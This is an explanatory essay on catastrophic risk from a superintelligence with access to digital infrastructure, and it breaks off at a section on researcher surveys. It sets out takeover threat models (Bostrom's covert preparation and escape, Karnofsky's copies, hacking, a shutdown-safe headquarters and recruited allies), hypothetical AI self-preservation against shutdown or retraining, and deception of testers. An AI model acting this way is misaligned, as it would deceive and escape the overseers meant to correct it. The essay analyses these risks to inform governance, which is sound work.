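# Superintelligence with access to the world's digital infrastructure: the catastrophic risks and the case for governing it in advance

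## What is the scenario, and where did the worry come from?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. People who worry about one usually argue that it could do irreparable harm if it were able to act through the networks that carry money, messages and the control of machinery. They fear it could kill everyone, permanently take control of the future from humans, or keep a tyranny in power indefinitely. They conclude that governments need rules in place before the system exists, because afterwards may be too late. Several of the people who developed the argument about harm accepted it but rejected this conclusion.

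### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses much the same wording, defining it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

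This is a high standard. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does not meet it, because chess is one narrow domain, and even there Bostrom thought the machine was not vastly better than the best players. Corporations and the scientific community don't meet it either. They can do things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and at many tasks they do worse than a single person. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The mention of social skills also matters, because a system that is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless with people would get much less done by email.

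Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly a system that can do what a capable person can do across all kinds of tasks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". These definitions leave open how long it would take to get from one to the other. Once one human-level system exists, its owners can copy it at almost no cost, as long as they have the hardware to run the copies. They might also run it faster, and at a million times human speed, a year of thought would take about 31 seconds.

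The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would make a mind superintelligent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and suggested that a thousand years of thinking like a dog might not produce one human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would mean thinking better as well as faster, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what that would be like.

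### The ladder of access

How clever a system is and how much it can reach are separate matters. Access means the set of actions a system can carry out through networks. Digital infrastructure means the networks, data centres, cloud services, software and connected control systems on which communication, finance and utilities run. Access comes in degrees, and a ladder is a reasonable picture of them:

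1. Reading: an assistant searches the web and looks through its owner's inbox for a lost receipt.
2. Messaging: it writes to the dentist to move an appointment.
3. Running code: it writes a small program that sorts the holiday photographs, and runs it on the family laptop.
4. Spending money: it buys a train ticket with a saved card.
5. Administering other systems: it does the work of an office IT desk, resetting passwords and deciding who may open which folder.
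6. Operating machinery: it turns down the heating in an office block, or steers a forklift around a warehouse.

The order is rough. A system that can only send messages, but to a hundred million people, may matter more than one that runs a thermostat. The rungs also overlap. A message can ask a person to make a payment or open a valve, so a system on the second rung can sometimes act through somebody on the sixth. Bostrom considered an extreme case, a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer that could only exchange text with its handlers. He thought it might talk them into letting it out.

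Where the leaking stops, it stops at a chokepoint, a step that nobody can complete without separate authorisation or a physical act. For example, a bank may telephone before it releases a large transfer, or an engineer may have to throw a switch by hand. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about how many such steps there are, and whether a persuasive enough system could get people to let it through them.

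### The outcomes, and who or what might bring them about

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would qualify.

Permanent loss of control is harder to picture, since people might survive it and even live comfortably. Their condition is called disempowerment, meaning that they no longer have effective influence over events. Bostrom described a "false utopia" that looks desirable to us now but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and recommended thinking about how people treat animals.

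Another fear is that despotism could last through lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer remove or change a ruler, a regime or a set of goals. Until now, tyrants have lost power because they died, lost wars or fell out with their generals.

Most of the literature starts its account of the causes with misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He offered this simplified case to illustrate an arbitrary goal, not as a forecast.

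A system that does exactly what its owners tell it to do can be just as dangerous if the owners are the wrong people. Alongside his paperclip example, Bostrom listed the risk that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve themselves or whoever commissioned it. Better alignment would not reduce this risk and could increase it, because a despot would want a machine that obeys. Gradual dependence is a danger even if nobody means harm. Institutions hand one decision after another to systems that make those decisions better, until nobody is left who could take them back.

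These causes and outcomes can combine. A government might build a superintelligence to keep itself in power and then lose control of it, which would start as the second cause and end as the first. Superintelligence is the highest level of AI ability, but Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level, so weaker systems carry dangers of their own.

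### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the most common explanation of how systems that people can build could lead to one far more capable than people. AI systems would build better AI systems, which would then do the same, with little or no human involvement. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). He imagined a machine that beats the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

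The argument is valid as far as it goes, but it doesn't specify how many further improvements each improvement leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) compares the process to the first nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom caused some average number of further atoms to split. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single improvement produces about 1,670 in all before the process dies out, but if the average is 1.0006, the process never dies out by itself. An AI's builders could therefore add ability slowly and steadily, see nothing dramatic for years, and then push the average above 1.

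Crossing that threshold need not mean a sudden explosion, though. At 1.0006, the rate of improvement takes more than 1,100 rounds to double, and how long that takes depends on the length of a round. Rewriting some code might take minutes, but training a large model takes much longer, and building a chip factory takes years. Bostrom thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence might be "a matter of days rather than years". Good's reasoning implies that AI would keep improving, provided that each generation keeps finding improvements worth making, but it doesn't establish how fast.

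Human engineers with good tools might also build a superintelligence one step at a time, without the loop, which would leave more chances to stop and examine the work.

### From Turing to the extinction statement

The worry is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) expected that once machines had started to think, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas on the subject. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from 1951, in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if that worked, he said, people would feel greatly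 humbled as a species.

Good added the mechanism, which Muehlhauser traces to a 1959 paper. His mood was quite different from Turing's. His 1966 paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good argued that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000, which did not happen, as sceptics can fairly point out.

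Vinge challenged Good's condition at a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, arguing that Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. One of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. He was pessimistic about governing such machines in advance, and later proposals for rules have had to answer his objection. Every advance in automation, he wrote, brings such a competitive advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first.

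Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of the chapter with the reactor comparison, separated ability from motive. His example was that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but this doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He argued that the same error occurs in claims that a powerful AI will wipe people out and in claims that it will cure their diseases, because both leave out how the AI would come to have that goal. He expected the real danger to come from builders who wrongly believe, with little reason, that their AI will be friendly. At the time he saw little use in legal limits on supercomputers, because laptops would soon be as powerful.

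Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas together in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. In the book Bostrom argued that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that a wide range of systems would pursue certain instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, because these help with nearly any other aim. He also sketched how one system might take over. His earlier policy views had been less alarming than his examples. In 2003 he had concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could then help with other dangers.

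For half a century, the people who described the danger mostly did not ask for laws. By May 2023, people inside the industry were asking for regulation. On 22 May, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That is arguably a lower bar than Bostrom's, since his definition of superintelligence excluded corporations. They proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as AI Business reported in *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*.

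Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, signed it, as did Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, estimate the probability, propose a policy or mention superintelligence, but its signatories made it hard to go on treating the idea as science fiction.

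### Where AI stands in late 2026

By early October 2026 the strongest systems were well past expert level in some areas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had already broken into the systems of outside companies during tests. METR, a research group, measures how long a task such agents can finish. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The developers themselves describe systems well short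 of superintelligence. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people set the priorities. More than half of its successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

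## What could a superintelligent system do through computer networks?

A superintelligence on a network would start with no hands, no bank account and no legal standing. It could still take over, the argument goes, by using its intellect to get something useful, such as computing power or somebody's trust, and then using that to get more until nobody could stop it. Each step would work only if the system found an opening and people failed to react in time. We assume for now that the system seeks power, whatever the reason.

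### Bostrom's superpowers

The standard account is chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to a system trying to take control of the world:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
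- Social manipulation: winning support, and getting people to let it out.
- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: inventing weapons and means of surveillance.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on everything else.

An ability counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that breaks into computers better than any human team, but not better than all the world's security staff and software combined, does not have a hacking superpower. But a system can use one ability to develop others. A system that is very good at AI research but very bad at dealing with people could use its research ability to give itself social skills.

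Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the seed AI does most of the work of improving itself, sets off an intelligence explosion, and perhaps acquires whatever superpowers it lacked. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the overt implementation phase, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't get in the way.

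The argument depends almost entirely on the second phase, in which the system improves itself. A system that emerges with all six superpowers outclasses everyone else combined, by definition, so it is hard to see how it would then lose. Anyone who doubts that software could improve itself that much has to ask what a less capable system could do, and the answer depends heavily on which channel it uses.

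Bostrom opens the chapter by claiming that a slightly expanded set of mental functions gave humans their dominance over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading guide quotes, objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule them.

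Members of the reading group added that people today are far more powerful than people were 20,000 years ago, although intelligence has changed too little since then to explain the difference. The stock of knowledge, writing and tools has grown. I find this convincing as history, but it is less reassuring about AI than it seems, because an AI trained on most of what people have written starts with a good part of that stock. Still, the history suggests that intelligence leads to power mainly through existing tools and institutions, which people will also be using.

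*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence. One is the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people do, and another is a quantity on a single scale. An argument that switches between these two can make it seem that a system that is excellent at many tasks must also be excellent at taking over the world.

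### How much power would be enough?

Bostrom's benchmark is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a ruler has to withstand every later attack.

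Kaj Sotala thought a decisive strategic advantage was too high a bar to be the only one. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) defined a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", which he took to mean serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. A system could have a major advantage without a decisive one if, for example, it wrecked both civilisation and itself.

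A system could meet the lower bar without being superintelligent. Sotala argued that it might need only one or two "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. This answers part of the complaint about the single scale, since a system would have to be better than people only at the tasks that cause the damage, not at everything. How good it has to be depends on the defences. Sotala noted that whoever is authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence.

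The lower bar also changes when a system might act. A lone superintelligence could wait until it was sure to win. If several systems are rivals, each may fear that another will move first and act while its own chances are still poor. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems do this and cause enormous damage before people contain them.

### Computing power and copies

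The owner of a program can copy it instead of hiring and training new workers, and anyone with an account can rent a server remotely. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky used these facts to make an argument that does not require superintelligence. He assumed only a system that could do whatever a person working remotely could do, and asked how many copies of it there would be.

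Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky, using figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on the computing needs of advanced AI, assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running roughly 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky compared these 300 million copies with a world working-age population of about 5 billion. They would also outnumber the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

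The number of copies is much smaller with present-day figures. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their best models, but 10^27 FLOP is a round guess for a very large training run in 2026, about double what outsiders estimated for the largest models of 2025. If running a copy still takes 10^14 FLOP per second, that much compute could run about 317,000 copies for a year. A group that size, comparable to the workforce of a very large company, could do a lot of harm but could not outnumber humanity.

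Every input here is a guess. Karnofsky's 10^14 is a tenth of the report's central estimate for running a copy, so using the central estimate would divide both results by ten. His 10^30 is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing available for training in 2036. The calculation also covers only the computing used for one training run, and the world has much more hardware than that. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more machines and find ways to run more copies on each, which could soon take their number into the billions.

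The arithmetic leaves out the least certain input, the assumption that one copy does the work of one skilled person. If each copy needs a person to step in every few hours, 300 million copies need a lot of people. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so 300 million of them may bring fewer new ideas than 300 million different people would. The copies would also have to cooperate. Karnofsky didn't go into detail about how, but he suggested that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

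The copies must also stay switched on. Researchers have tested the copying of the files, but running the copies also requires many suitable chips, somebody to pay for the electricity, and nobody questioning what the machines are doing. Karnofsky accepted that the threat of shutdown would make this harder, and thought the system would look for an "AI headquarters", property that is safe from shutdown and belongs on paper to a human ally. Limiting human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers might not help either. Karnofsky quoted Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single escaped copy could rent the remaining computers with little competition.

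### Money

Computer programs already trade shares, and people earn good livings online without meeting their clients. So a system that can do skilled remote work can earn money, at least if somebody lets it have an account. Karnofsky imagined such a system making money by trading and inventing valuable technology, with human allies holding the assets where the law requires a person.

Whether a superintelligent system could go on to gather a large share of the world's wealth by trading is speculative. Large orders move prices against the trader, so a system with a trillion pounds could not trade as easily as one with a million. Competing funds will have AI systems too. In the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 8*, one member predicted that governments would shut the stock markets rather than tolerate such a system, and that anyone who wanted to buy shares would have to do so on the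 trading floor, signing on paper.

Money in a bank is the bank's promise to pay, and a court can freeze it. A large fortune therefore helps a superintelligent system only while its ownership looks legitimate, or while the people who could freeze it profit from leaving it alone. But the system doesn't need a trillion pounds to rent a warehouse full of servers. If it used modest sums, banks and tax offices would have to spot one unusual customer among millions.

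### Entry into other systems

Software has flaws, and people use them to break into computer systems. States have also used code to damage physical machines. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, though it did not end Iran's nuclear programme.

Karnofsky went much further, picturing AI systems that enter computers worldwide until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. He also imagined them finding security holes in their own company's servers and convincingly faking useful work while doing something else. His evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. He cited a list of serious breaches, some quotations about the state of computer security, and a cartoon, which he called "not-exactly-rigorous evidence". The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence for the first step, entering computers.

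The later steps are much harder. Breaking into a hospital's records doesn't give an attacker access to a nearby power station, which has different equipment and staff. Keeping control of many systems at once is harder still, because their owners can disconnect them, restore backups or work by hand for a while. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so an attacking system's success depends on its lead over them. That lead might be large if the attacker is the best system in the world, and it would also help the attacker if utilities take years to install repairs. Karnofsky added a more worrying possibility, that the AI systems helping the defenders might coordinate with the attackers.

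### Persuasion

Persuasion, unlike the other channels, has been tested in large controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversation typically took 14 minutes. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political.

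The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and they had plenty of help. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
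|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote much more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were associated with similar amounts of persuasion.

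The fourth experiment tested whether people could be persuaded to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the professionals by about 7.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants. Among those who answered again about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect on giving from either the AI or the human persuaders.

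The experiments show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled strangers in a text conversation. But moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is very different from what a takeover requires, such as getting an engineer to throw a switch that she knows she shouldn't. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and had little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the AI's lead may not hold against people whom the listener already knows and trusts, and that messaging services may not let an AI reach its targets.

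However, the system only needs to persuade a few people in the right jobs, not the average person, and it can try many of them at once without tiring. The result about speed suggests that slowing the conversation down would be a partial defence. Chokepoints also help, since a bank clerk can still make the required phone call however good the argument was.

### Hired people and automated laboratories

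Most physical work still needs people or machines on site, but a system without a body can pay for both. People routinely do jobs for clients they have never met, and commercial laboratories make things to order. Karnofsky thought the system could also recruit allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or sincerely promising them better treatment once it was in charge. He compared the danger to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

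A system could plausibly hire a courier, but the takeover argument depends on it being able to run a large secret project through people who either don't understand what they are making or don't mind. Human conspiracies often fail because someone gets frightened, greedy or curious. A very good manager could give each person only a small, innocent-looking part, but dividing the work into more parts means more lost deliveries and more queries about invoices. Suppliers of dangerous materials may ask who the customer is. Experiments also take time, however clever the person or program that designed them.

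Using robots instead of people would remove some of these difficulties, such as the risk that workers talk about what they are doing. But building robots currently requires factories with many human workers.

### When people hand over the access

All of these obstacles shrink if people give the system access voluntarily. Sotala listed several reasons they might: profit or competitive pressure, crime, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, or desperation, for instance when the owner is close to death. A system may also be in charge while officially confined. If it only advises a company but has never been wrong, no manager will want to risk a career by ignoring it.

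Sotala (2016) explained in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that such gradual dependence could arise because the incentive to develop more AI systems and hand over control to them gets stronger as they make up more of the economy. Karnofsky also expected companies to run huge numbers of AI systems because doing so is profitable, possibly including systems that operate robots and weapons.

I find this more plausible than the secret warehouse because it needs no superpowers and each step looks sensible to the person who takes it. It is probably also slower, and it happens in the open, so people have more chances to notice and change their minds, though they may not use those chances.

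### A takeover story and a historical conquest

The best-known recent version of the fast story is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company builds an AI called Sable, which gets copies of itself running outside the company's control. It makes money and works through human helpers. An engineered disease then kills many people, and the survivors rely on AI more than ever to keep society running. Eventually Sable no longer needs them, and humanity dies out.

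Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would go this way. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, but predicting its moves would take an equally good player. However, both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and a good human player can beat Stockfish with a large enough head start in pieces. In the real world, people start with all the power stations, armies and off switches. Much of the disagreement is about how large a head start that gives them.

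A detailed story is also less likely than it feels. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of success whatever happened before. The whole plan then has about a 33% chance of working. Sotala agreed with critics who complained about "burdensome details" in the usual scenario, but answered that there are many routes. If there were five independent routes, each with only a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 41%. I made up these numbers to illustrate the two arguments. Real routes aren't independent, because one good safeguard may block several of them and one very capable system may open them all.

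Writers often cite Hernán Cortés as evidence that a small force can beat a large one. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire. Better technology and planning don't fully explain his victory. Most of the army that took the city came from the Tlaxcalans and other indigenous peoples, who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. In 1520 the Aztecs had driven him out of the city, inflicting heavy losses. Smallpox, which he hadn't planned, then killed a large part of the population, and more Spanish ships arrived with men and supplies.

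The analogy between Cortés and an escaped AI is strongest when it comes to allies. Cortés didn't need to be stronger than the Aztec empire because he could exploit its divisions, and a persuasive AI would find plenty of divisions to exploit today. The analogy is weaker on nearly everything else. Cortés had soldiers with him and a kingdom across the sea that could send more, while an escaped AI would depend on hardware and electricity that its opponents supply. The Aztecs had never met anything like the Spaniards, whereas people have been debating the possibility of an AI takeover since 1951. People will also have AI systems of their own, though it isn't certain that those systems would side with them.

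## Why might it act against people, and how likely do experts think that is?

The standard explanation for why a superintelligent system might seek power is that power helps with almost any task. The system could therefore seek it in pursuit of a goal that sounds harmless, without a grudge against people or an instruction to take over the world. How likely this is remains a matter of judgement, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

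### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a system with a goal would tend to study its own workings, improve itself, protect itself and try to acquire resources. His examples include a chess-playing robot, which would have a reason to stop people from switching it off because it could not win games while it was off.

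Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* gave the argument its usual form. Its list of things that would help with nearly any goal includes survival, self-improvement, resources, better technology and keeping the goal itself unchanged. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it will make fewer if its developers retrain it to pursue a different goal, so it has a reason to avoid retraining.

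The argument rests on five claims:

1. The system has a goal and chooses its actions by predicting which of them will achieve it.
2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee that the goal is the one its developers had in mind.
3. Whatever the goal, more resources and continued operation usually improve the chances of achieving it.
4. People hold most of the resources and can switch the system off, so they are in its way.
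5. The system expects that taking control from people would succeed, and would serve its goal better than cooperating with them.

A superintelligent system could act against people without malice or consciousness, just as a chess program can take your queen without disliking you or feeling anything. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that a system need not hate people to harm them. If they threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources, harming them could be useful to it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

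Any of the five claims can be false. A program that translates a sentence and then stops does not plan ahead. Some goals make power useless or counterproductive. *Basic AI drives*, an article on the LessWrong forum's wiki, gives the examples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. A system whose only goal is to finish a tax return by five o'clock has little use for a data centre that takes two years to build. Developers might also succeed in giving a system the goals they intended, an exception Omohundro allows for with the word "unless".

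The claim about taking control is probably the weakest. Even if power would help a system, seizing it may not be its best plan. Most people could use more money, but few rob banks, partly because they expect to get caught and partly because they care about other things. A system in a weak position would likewise do better by cooperating, but its position may improve. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could behave well long after its release because a bid for power isn't yet worth the risk of detection. But he also allows that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly without making it trustworthy in other respects.

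### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the worry confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people associate the two because humans descend from primates that competed for rank. They wrote that intelligence by itself no more creates a wish to rule than horns do. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, they argued, but AI systems did not evolve and will have one only if somebody builds it in.

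Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in an online exchange the same year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. If a person might switch it off on the way and it can prevent that, the plan most likely to deliver the coffee includes doing so. This is true even though the robot has no built-in survival instinct and no interest in ruling anyone. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive ends once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards.

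Russell seems right that a goal of staying switched on can arise from an ordinary task. LeCun's better point is about safeguards, but it relies on developers being able to build them in reliably, which is a claim about engineering rather than about the nature of intelligence. Developers today train a system by rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest, rather than writing out its objectives line by line, so it may not learn what they intended. In Carlsmith's example, a developer penalises a system for lying. The system may learn not to lie, or it may learn not to tell lies that the developer would detect, and the two look the same on the developer's tests.

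### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report breaks the worry into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. The report considers AI systems that can make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. This is a lower standard than superintelligence.

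| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, doing perhaps $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
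| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expects the danger to come from systems that do very well in testing, since nobody would knowingly release one that is useless or openly disobedient. A misaligned system whose goals would be served by release has a strong reason to behave well if it can tell that it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises in slightly different terms, treats this kind of awareness as a precondition for the danger.

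Carlsmith also asks readers to imagine laboratory chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for their clients in exchange for food and entertainment, but they would take power for themselves if that got them more of both. He thinks some people would want to keep the animals locked up, but that others would give them what they needed during a pandemic or a close Senate race.

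The 40% estimate for complete disempowerment leaves a good chance that people will correct the problem. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and get caught, in episodes he calls "warning shots". The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 arguably qualify. After a serious episode, governments might ban whole classes of system. He notes that countries have held back from human cloning, and that accidents led some of them to build fewer nuclear power stations. But he doubts that warnings will be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, for example, and global warming is still getting worse. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they are better at judging what they can get away with.

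Modest disagreements about the premises change the total considerably. Doubling the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems gives 10.3%. Cutting the 40% for complete disempowerment to 10%, on the view that people would almost always regain control, gives 1.3%. Taking it as certain that people will build and deploy such systems, which is easier to believe in 2026 than in 2021, gives 9.9% with everything else unchanged. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. Hardly anyone could defend their answers to within ten points, so the 5% is best read as a range from the low single figures to the low teens.

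Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note saying it had risen to more than 10%.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of each stage is the wrong method. Yudkowsky, who calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", argues that almost anything will look unlikely if you divide it into enough stages and give each a moderate probability. People tend to forget that the later stages should become more likely if the earlier ones are true. For instance, if developers have deployed systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, somebody has already ignored many warnings, which makes a full loss of control more likely than it seems today. Carlsmith's probabilities allow for this in principle, because each is conditional on the ones before, and he added an appendix on the pitfalls of multi-step arguments. But people may not be able to really imagine a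 world in which five suppositions have already come true.

The product also covers only one route to disaster, and only through 2070. It leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power. On the other hand, a single premise can hide many steps, any of which might fail. The method is still useful because someone who estimates 1% and someone who estimates 50% can go through the table and see which rows they disagree on.

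### Surveys of AI researchers

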